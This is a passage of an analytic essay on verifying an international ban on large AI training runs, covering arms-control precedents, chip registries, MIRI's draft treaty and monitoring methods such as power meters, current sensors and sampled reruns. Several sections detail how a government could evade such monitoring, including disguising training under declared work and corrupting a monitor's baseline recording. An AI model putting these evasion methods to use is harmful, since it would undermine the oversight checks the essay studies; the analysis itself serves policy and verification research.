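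The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows why a ban is harder to check from a distance when the banned object resembles a lawful one. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers within three years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). These missiles were small and rode on mobile launchers, so satellites could lose track of them. The treaty also did not ban longer-range missiles. Under Article VI, which the Los Angeles Times (1987) printed, each side could keep making a lawful missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one.

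That clause meant that inspectors had to examine lawful missiles to rule out banned ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that about thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans at Votkinsk used a scanner called Cargoscan. According to Coe and Vaynman, Washington had devised a sensor that would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of lawful ones. Some friction remained. In March 1990, a railcar carrying a lawful intercontinental missile left the plant, which Lifflander (2015) describes as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

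American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final arrangement limited coverage by permanently monitoring only one factory on each side, and the sensor limited depth. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

The change was partly political. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals had resisted inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can lead governments that expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. This seems to describe the Soviet Union in the 1980s, so the properties of a technology may not be the whole explanation.

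### Chemical plants and breweries

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 reaches far into civilian industry because companies use many of the ingredients of chemical weapons to make ordinary products. Governments have to declare plants that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. During the negotiations, chemical companies pressed for limits on these inspections to protect their trade secrets.

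As Iraq showed, inspecting declared plants is not enough, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets one member demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. This power worried even its supporters. In 1984 the Office of the US Secretary of Defense favored unimpeded access to all military and government-owned sites, but the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviet Union could use it to enter facilities unrelated to chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that, in practice, challenge inspections go unused when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. They suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

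A ban on biological weapons is even harder to verify. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing verification regime. Daley does not attribute this to the technology alone, since talks on adding one also broke down over commercial confidentiality, export controls and research on defenses against biological attack.

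Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological weapons the same scores. Both are hard to tell from civilian products, have few military uses, and have large civilian industries behind them. Yet they rank chemical weapons as difficult but manageable and biological weapons as nearly hopeless. The two properties they score cannot explain why only one of these bans has inspectors. Quantity, which a compute threshold also measures, is probably part of the answer. An army needs chemical agents by the ton, while a microbe multiplies from a tiny sample, so small laboratories matter much more to a biological inspector than to a chemical one.

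### Where AI training belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail. They reason that military and civilian systems would differ in their code, which no government would let a rival read. They suggest regulating what governments do with AI instead, but admit that others could then respond only after the damage was done.

A FLOP limit largely avoids that problem. But by Vaynman and Volpe's tests, a large run is still hard to tell from other work, because an operator can switch a cluster from inference to training by loading different software. Integration is also very high because, as Daley points out, a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

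A training run also leaves no physical trace like the uranium particles that exposed Iraq's nuclear program. The chips are much as they were before, and the operator can copy the finished model elsewhere and delete the records. An inspector who arrives a month later may find a data center doing exactly what its owner declared.

Daley puts large-scale computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, which seems right for the largest training runs. A site with thousands of AI chips needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and the chip supply chain has few suppliers, so in this respect training is closer to chemical weapons than to microbes. The resemblance weakens as the ban's threshold is lowered to cover smaller runs.

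### What shows from outside a data center

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to look for forbidden computing without the suspected country's permission, and at least one way to defeat each.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, waste heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake or the sea |
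| Power data | Unusually high electricity use | Disguise the load, or build inside a power plant |
| Customs records | More chips arriving than declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use old ones |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and what happens in them | Keep the staff small and isolated |

Combining the methods should make cheating harder, because a government that buries a data center still has to obtain its chips and keep its engineers quiet. Nobody has tested the combination against a government trying to hide a large cluster, and Wasil and colleagues warn that a government might cheat by spreading the computing over several smaller sites.

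Apart from the whistleblowers, these methods mostly find places and equipment. Power data come closest to measuring a run, since energy use gives a rough estimate of the FLOP performed. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, which is plausible for current hardware. A thousand chips that reach 10^24 FLOP in just under twelve days would then use about 420 megawatt-hours. A data center with a steady load of 50 megawatts uses that much in a little over eight hours, so its electricity meter could show that the site was busy but not that a forbidden run was part of the total. The same run in its own building would draw 1.5 megawatts, as many factories do.

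Wasil and colleagues likewise expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. When they wrote, the most powerful models took about 10^25 FLOP to train, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. Premise 2 is therefore right about individual runs but too strong about large sites. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding a huge undeclared data center, but they cannot tell from its roof or power line what its chips are computing.

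Treaties can make it easier to check compliance from a distance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Ten clauses forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation, and seven forbid concealment. All seventeen are in bilateral treaties. A US–Chinese agreement could copy them, for example by forbidding either side to hide a data center's heat, but a worldwide treaty with such clauses would be new.

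In the same data, treaties with many members use inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, against 4.9 percent for treaties between two parties, and these institutions use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as governments that inspect each other. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and the database records only treaties that governments concluded, so it cannot show how often disputes over inspection prevented one. The percentages also don't measure whether any mechanism caught cheating. Some of this remote monitoring still requires access to the site. The IAEA's cameras work around the clock without an inspector in the room, but they are inside declared plants, and a government had to let the agency in to install them.

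## How many chips and data centers would have to be counted

Under premise 3, inspectors must count all the hardware capable of a banned run, whoever owns it, because outsiders cannot tell what the chips in a building are computing. The burden depends mostly on the size of the smallest cluster worth counting. If breaking the ban took at least 29,000 chips, inspectors would only have to check a few very rich companies and governments. If 20 chips were enough, they would also have to check university departments and research hospitals. The number of chips needed also falls as training methods improve.

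### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. It is much like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep for uranium, but chips are easier to count because each is a separate object that can have its own serial number.

Counting AI chips begins at the factories. A specialized plant prints the main processor on silicon, other companies make the stacks of fast memory that go with it, and further plants join the two, test the result and build it into servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 processor plants are needed for AI chips. Inspectors at those plants could record each chip before it left.

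After that, the registry has to record every sale and move. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a government must give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, even within the country, and inspectors may watch the transfer. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and keep using them.

Sales records show where a chip was delivered, but someone has to confirm that it is still there. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if inspectors had access to the buildings.

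A chip could also report its location remotely. It would hold a secret key for signing messages, and nobody without the key could forge its signature. Servers in several known places would each send the chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometers in a hundredth of a second. The signal has to go both ways, so a reply within that time puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. Combining the replies narrows the area. This method reveals only a rough location and doesn't require anyone to enter the building, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the replies. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect the key from a well-funded government. The MIRI draft allows two to five years to develop chips that are secure enough.

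Neither method finds chips that were sold before the registry existed. To find those, inspectors would first compare the past sales records of chip and server makers with what owners declare. They could also interview people who build data centers and pay owners to hand in their chips. Some chips would still be hard to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that researchers use as a yardstick for AI computing.

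With all this in place, the inspectors' central calculation is a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips certified destroyed − chips confirmed at known sites

Suppose factories have made 5 million chips, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 200,000 and confirmed the location of 4.75 million. Then 50,000 chips, or 1 percent of the total, are missing. By the arithmetic below, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours and 10^26 in two months. A registry can be 99 percent complete and still miss enough hardware for a banned run. Scher and colleagues reject registering only new chips for this reason. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

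### Why MIRI would track chips and not buildings

Governments could register large data centers instead of chips, which would be simpler. Scher and Thiergart would like governments to monitor data-center construction too, but argue that chips are the better target.

Data centers large enough to matter are easy to miss. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts. By a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centers worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so such a site would not stand out. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, and 20 clusters of 5,000 chips might together do the work of one cluster of 100,000. Sites will also become harder to detect from their power use, because the computing that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same work would need less than a sixth of the electricity in four years.

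Registering buildings would also burden many owners who have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity went to other kinds of computing, and some data centers held governments' classified networks. Inspectors who visited every data center would still end up asking whether it contained AI chips. A chip registry would leave most of these owners alone, so it is narrower in this respect.

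The supply chain is another reason. Very few companies can make advanced chips, but many can put up a building with good cooling and a strong power connection.

### The register in MIRI's draft treaty

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a ban at 10^24 FLOP, an approval rule from 10^22, and a limit of 10^23 on further training of models that existed before the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Many of them are free to download, so a treaty could not take them back, but it could forbid large changes to them.

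To support these limits, the hardware rule covers any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s if the chips are in one place, share fast connections or work together on a task. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Newer chips count for more, and a single cabinet of Nvidia's GB200 chips exceeds the threshold. Governments must keep every covered cluster in a facility they have declared. They must also register its location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the connections between them. They must update the register at least every 90 days.

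Private owners would keep their chips. A large data center could stay in place, with continuous checks on how its chips are used. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

MIRI chose 16 chips partly because of how long a cluster that size would need to reach its training limits. It estimates that 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where approval is required, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the approval rule quickly but would need years to break the ban. By the same reasoning, a milder ban starting at 10^26 FLOP would put the line at 1,600 chips.

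Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000 too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They call a threshold of 16 chips "challenging" and accept that it might have to drop to 8.

Article V of the draft gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the paper's appendix on finding chips sets a slower schedule. Monitoring would reach clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those between 16 and 100 in about two years. The slower schedule is more plausible. Since a few large sites hold most of the world's AI computing, the first ten days would cover most of the chips but leave out most of the owners.

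Monitoring of new chips starts at the plants that make the processors and fast memory, and continues through packaging, testing and sale until the chips are installed at a declared site. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Members may sell chips to one another, with approval presumed. But the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chip-making equipment, even to another member, because a country could join, build its own factories and then withdraw.

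Countries that stay out of the ban would find it very hard to buy AI chips, since members would normally refuse to sell to them. They could still rent computing in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the chips. The draft's broadest hardware rule would require members to get authorization before selling these countries any other chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

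### How many chips a banned run needs

An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second. If it achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice, it performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day

In 100 days, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 29,000 chips, and a run of 10^24 about 290. Scher and colleagues make assumptions that favor a cheater. They assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which roughly doubles their rated speed, and achieve half of that higher speed. On those assumptions, 117 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

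These figures hold only for today's methods. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If training a model took 10,000 H100s in 2022, about 1,000 would have been enough to train an equally capable one in 2024.

A government that wanted to go on banning models of the same ability would have to lower its threshold at the same rate. The number of chips that could break the ban after t years would be

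N(t) = N(0) ÷ r^t

where r is the yearly gain in efficiency. The table shows how many H100s could perform a banned run in 100 days. The 6-fold rate is hypothetical and shows how much depends on r.

| Years after the ban | 10^26 at the start, 3-fold gains | 10^26 at the start, 6-fold gains | 10^24 at the start, 3-fold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 290 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 | 96 |
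| 2 | 3,200 | 800 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 | 11 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 | 4 |

If a ban's threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and is lowered to match 3-fold annual gains in efficiency, it would reach about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after four years, close to where MIRI would start. A registration threshold of 16 H100s, lowered at the same rate, would fall below a single chip within three years.

### Would the gains continue under a ban?

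The 3-fold figure is an average over past years, and progress has been uneven. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed about 7-fold on its own, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another invention like that could bring two years of the table's gains at once, and they worry that governments would get little warning. Scher and Thiergart add that AI systems may speed up these gains by taking over much of the research that produces them. The hypothetical 6-fold rate is therefore plausible for a year of unusually fast progress, though it would be hard to sustain for four years.

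Hardware is also improving, with buyers getting about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Combined with 3-fold gains in efficiency, that would cut the cost of training a model of given ability almost 4-fold a year. More people could then afford a banned run, even if the registry measured every chip correctly.

But the table assumes that research goes on as before, and a ban would change that. Companies look for better training methods partly because they can use them in ever larger runs, and they need some large runs to learn whether a method works at that scale. A ban would remove that incentive and prevent those tests. MIRI would go further and restrict the research itself. If gains slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the 29,000 chips in the first row would fall to about 5,700 after four years, and would take almost eleven years to reach 360.

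A ban could also speed up research on efficiency. Under a fixed cap on computing, the only lawful way to build a stronger model is to use the permitted amount better, so some researchers who now work on scale would turn to efficiency. No government has ever capped training runs worldwide, so there is no evidence on which effect would be larger. Efficiency gains seem likely to slow somewhat, because much of today's work depends on money that large runs attract, but probably not enough for a threshold to stay fixed for decades.

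How many chips must be counted also depends on the ban's purpose. Scher and Thiergart point out that whoever has the most computing tends to have the best model at any time, because better methods help large developers as well as small ones. A treaty meant only to keep one country from pulling far ahead of another could therefore keep covering only the largest clusters. MIRI's treaty is meant to stop anyone from ever building a model above a certain level of danger, so what a small cluster can do matters even if a large one can do more.

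### Who would have to register

At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 chips, an H100 costs about $31,000. Scher and Thiergart's figure for a 5,000-chip site implies about 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Governments have no full list of who owns AI chips, so the last column of this table is inferred from cost.

| H100s needed for a 100-day run | Approximate price | Power draw | Who could own that many |
|---|---|---|---|
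| 29,000 | $900 million | 35 megawatts | The largest cloud and AI companies, a few governments |
| 290 to 360 | $9–11 million | 350–430 kilowatts | Also smaller cloud firms, supercomputing centers, rich universities, large drug companies and banks |
| 22 | $700,000 | 26 kilowatts | Also university departments, research hospitals, film studios and start-ups |
| 4 | $125,000 | 5 kilowatts | Also single laboratories, small firms and a few wealthy hobbyists |

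Inspectors would have to set the registration threshold below the number of chips needed for a banned run, because several small clusters might be used together. Eighteen groups of 16 H100s have about as much computing power as the 290 chips in the second row. The MIRI draft forbids owners from linking small stocks of chips or moving them to avoid monitoring, and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales. It does not require people who own a single chip to register it.

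Cloud companies would have to register under any version of the ban, but their customers would not, because they hold no chips. A university that rents all its computing would therefore have nothing to declare. Many universities own chips, however, and a department with three servers of eight H100s each would exceed MIRI's threshold. So would a research hospital that trained its own models on three such servers, though a hospital that runs scan-reading software on a few chips would fall below the threshold.

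Graphics work is harder to classify. MIRI's definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for another purpose if it could be used effectively for AI. A good gaming card is very roughly a tenth as fast as an H100. By that measure, a studio with 200 such cards in one building could have to register even though it only makes films.

Monitoring would not affect most hobbyists at first, because few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 paper, most ordinary processors, and most graphics cards outside data centers, are too weak to need monitoring for now, but governments will have to revise this assessment as methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if present trends continue. They doubt that anyone could monitor them and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable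 to do so". They also consider the last row of the table unacceptable, so their plan has to stop the research that would lead to that outcome.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong for a ban at 10^26 FLOP, which in its early years could leave anyone with fewer than about a thousand chips unmonitored. It is nearly true for a ban at 10^24 FLOP. In Scher and Thiergart's most favorable case, inspectors need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centers. They think it more likely that the number will have to be much larger and will grow with time.

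### Why a few factories could do much of the work

Even if many organizations own AI chips, verification need not require large numbers of inspectors to visit them, because new chips can be counted at the few places where they are made. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think that two or three of its plants produce the type most AI chips use. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could record almost every new AI chip before a hospital or university bought it. The buyer would then only have to confirm the chip's location.

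The monitoring would also have little effect on other products made in those factories, such as phone processors. For now, AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large memory and their circuits for matrix multiplication.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since most governments do not recognize it as a state that could sign. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

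The concentration of chip production helps much less with chips already sold, which are spread among their owners. It also may not last, because China is building its own supply chain and American export controls give it a reason to hurry. A treaty that both countries joined could put inspectors in Chinese plants as well. If China stayed out, the registry would lack the producer that the other members most wanted to count.

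### What governments already track

Governments are already building parts of a registry for a different purpose, keeping advanced American chips away from China. Before the November 2026 rule on rented chips, American law required a license to send such chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule goes further. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said it wanted to stop customers from getting around the limits through data centers in third countries.

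Like the MIRI draft, the new rule sets a threshold. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives a company from China, or from another restricted country, access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The MIRI draft counts an H100 as 15,840 of these units, so the American threshold is about 758 H100s. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already provide access above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

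To find out who is renting computing power, the rule requires suppliers to ask foreign data centers whether any customers come from restricted countries. A refusal to answer is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Even businesses that have never had a Chinese customer must be able to show this. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia will require its data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access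 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The American licensing threshold would be too high to verify MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese company could rent just under 758 H100s without anyone needing a license and perform that much computation in about 38 days. The threshold would be adequate for a ban at 10^26 FLOP, because a run of that size would take the company more than ten years.

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted to countries such as China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would allow periodic audits, location signals or other methods, and would give the department a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move the chips back in time.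 The objection is fair, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from an MIT Technology Review report. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act, which still has to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia announced the same week that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install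 software that can show American auditors where its processors are.

A ban could build on these rules, which weaken the claim that it would be the first policy to monitor ordinary chip buyers. But China would not trust a company tracking its own chips for the American government as an inspector. The Chip Security Act also tracks only chips that leave the United States. An American data center with 100,000 H100s would have nothing to report under the act, but it would be among the first that Beijing wanted to count under a treaty with China.

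## What inspectors would learn from watching how chips are used

A complete chip registry would show where every AI chip was and who held it, but not what the chips were doing. Suppose a company registers 10,000 H100s and declares that it uses them only to answer customers' questions with finished models. If each chip performs 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, the company could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days and then go back to answering questions, without any change to its registry entry.

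Someone therefore has to check what owners do with their chips, and premise 4 is that this check discloses lawful work. How much it discloses depends on the method. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight earlier proposals, seven of which would station inspectors on site. Only three would have inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work, which takes more preparation but could reveal much less.

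### Inspectors and cameras

The simplest method is to let inspectors see everything. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests giving them read-only access to a laboratory's internal logs and company communications. Inspectors could also work alongside the staff, question them and examine the hardware, while AI agents searched the files for signs of a violation. A government could start almost immediately, because this method needs people and permissions more than new technology.

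These methods would probably expose a company that hid a large training run from its own government, since many engineers would have to keep quiet and leave no messages about it. They are weaker against a government helping the company cheat, because it could prepare a second set of logs and tell employees what to say. Inspectors would also learn far more than the size of the training runs, including plans for unreleased products, prices, security weaknesses and perhaps customers' data. If these were the only methods, premise 4 would be plainly true.

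Cameras reveal much less, because a server looks the same whether it is training a model or answering questions. They do show whether anyone removes a chip or changes a cable, so they would mainly help protect other equipment from tampering.

### Measuring power and current

A meter on the power supply doesn't require access to the company's files or rely on any chip or software that the operator controls. Inspectors could also add it to existing data centers. But it is difficult to infer computing activity from electricity use.

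Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, the most energy-intensive operations they measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because of the number format. An operator could declare work that might need a lot of energy, run it in a way that uses less, and use the energy saved for a hidden run. The metered total would still be consistent with honest work.

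Hidden work has to fit within two limits, one on energy and one on time:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + s

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy per operation of that work could lie anywhere between r_low and r_high, and r_hidden is the energy per operation of the cheapest hidden work. The term s allows for idle power, which the operator can also vary. The 2 is there because hidden work can use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. In the worst case for the inspectors, h is 0.42. With the measured energies in trillionths of a joule, the limits are

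0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

2 × 0.58 = 1.16

The energy meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do in its declared format. This is a worst case in which the cheater has every advantage at once. When Kimpson and colleagues staged real attacks, they hid work equal to 19 to 41 percent of capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run.

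Rerunning the declared work would show how much energy it needs and could lower the worst case to 34 percent. But inspectors would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays near 100 percent. The worst case falls to 5.9 percent with every restriction the paper considers, including an assumption about what kind of work the cheater would hide. Even that is a lot of computing at a large site. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden part would equal 5,900 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five days.

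Inspectors could instead check whether the current looks like permitted work, without estimating how much computing took place. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. His software learned only what permitted work (answering queries and idling) looked like. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of answering queries, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

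Two other teams had taught software to recognize training from examples. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy using a chip's electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent using readings taken on the chip. Kimpson reports that detection fell to between 43 and 88 percent against some disguises the software had not learned, although Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the loss with a second test. Kimpson's method doesn't require inspectors to guess how someone might cheat.

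The monitor requires an honest recording of the permitted work, made on the operator's own machines. Adding ninety seconds of training to the 28-minute recording that set the alarm level made the monitor completely miss the best-disguised run, and no alarm revealed the failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely and later test the monitor with their own training runs.

An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8 percent of the time the chip spent on ordinary non-AI computing, because nobody had declared that work. Kimpson suggests that an agreement could solve this by requiring operators to declare every kind of work they do. A ban on one activity would then require operators to declare all their others, which is much of what critics of narrow bans fear.

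False alarms would lead to more intrusion. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data center set off false alarms at the rate in Kimpson's test, inspectors would receive more than a thousand an hour, and each would be a reason to ask what the company was doing. The real rate could be very different, since he tested one chip running a small model and did not try disguises designed to defeat his detector.

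The sensor's readings can also reveal secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers recovered a model's design from a chip's magnetic field. An operator would want to control where the raw readings went, even if the inspectors cared only about the alarm.

### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could also reduce the need to watch for large training runs by making them impractical. During training, groups of chips work on different examples but need the same updated weights, so they exchange large amounts of data. Inference requires much less traffic between groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping connections fast within groups of, say, 128 chips and slowing those that leave the group. Text answers would still get out, but the weight updates for a larger run would not arrive in time.

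Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes. Sending a full set of updates over a link limited to 100 kilobits per second would take about 185 days, while sending a thousand-word answer would take about half a second. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that, with a year's notice, governments could securely install limiters that hold links to this speed, and could also remove the fast links.

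Inspectors would have to see the cables and protect the limiters, without needing to read any code. They would learn how the owner had arranged its chips and little else. But the limiters would burden lawful uses such as weather simulations, which often need fast links between many processors, and video generation, which sends out far more data than text generation.

Newer training methods weaken the limit because they let separate groups of chips train alone for long periods and combine their results only occasionally. If a cheater also compressed the updates a thousandfold, the 185 days would shrink to less than five hours, which a patient government might accept. Even without combining results, a single group of 128 H100s, running at the speed assumed for the 10,000 chips above, would complete 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months, though it would need about 60 years for 10^26. Link limits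 therefore suit a ban at 10^26 FLOP much better than the one MIRI proposes.

### Reports from the chip itself

Software on a chip could report on the jobs the chip runs. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. Software running there could examine a job and sign a statement such as "this run used less than 10^24 FLOP". The inspector would check the signature without seeing the model, the training data or the code.

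Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the idea still needs research before governments could rely on it. It cites an earlier assessment that detailed checks of a customer's work were "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". Nvidia's version also did not yet cover jobs that use several chips, as any large training run does, although the company had suggested its next generation might.

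Another design adds a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it connects to. A tamper-proof casing would destroy the chip if someone tried to open the casing. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In June 2026 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* still listed such devices among the proposed solutions.

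The deeper problem is who makes the secure part. A Chinese inspector would have to believe a statement signed by an American chip, and an American company would have to allow a device that China trusted into its servers. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, the United States and Russia talked about arms control for decades without agreeing on a chip design that both could trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can alter a chip's behavior without adding a circuit or changing its layout, a change that standard optical inspection would miss. A chip's report could in principle disclose less than any other method discussed so far, but it requires the most trust from the two sides.

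### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

To let inspectors rerun its computations, the operator divides them into segments, such as an hour of training or a batch of answers, and records the code, input, weights and output for each. It gives inspectors a hash of every record, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the record but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors then choose segments at random, get the full records and repeat the computation. The operator cannot rewrite a record after learning which segments they chose, because the new version would not match the hash.

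If a share f of the declared segments is false, each random choice has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest one. The chance that all n choices are honest is (1 − f)^n, so

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of segments involve cheating, inspectors who rerun 60 segments at random have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them. The number of reruns needed depends on the share of cheating that inspectors want to detect, and hardly at all on the total number of segments. If only 1 percent of segments involved cheating, they would need about 300 reruns for the same chance.

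A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computing, however, so it is a smaller share of the work at a larger site. The table shows how many segments inspectors would have to rerun for a 95 percent chance of catching one banned run hidden in a year's declared work. The calculation is based on segments of equal size and on each chip performing 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day all year.

| Chips at the site (H100s) | 10^24 FLOP as a share of the year's work | Reruns needed | 10^26 FLOP as a share of the year's work | Reruns needed |
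|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 37 | Not possible in a year | None |
| 10,000 | 0.79% | 380 | 79% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.079% | 3,800 | 7.9% | 37 |

Ten reruns a day would be enough even at the largest site under the lower threshold. If the operator divided its year into a million segments, repeating 3,800 of them would take 0.4 percent of its computing, or about 380 chips working all year. But the operator would have the model by the end of the year. Daley points out that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. To stop the run, inspectors would have to sample much more heavily or combine reruns with a live monitor.

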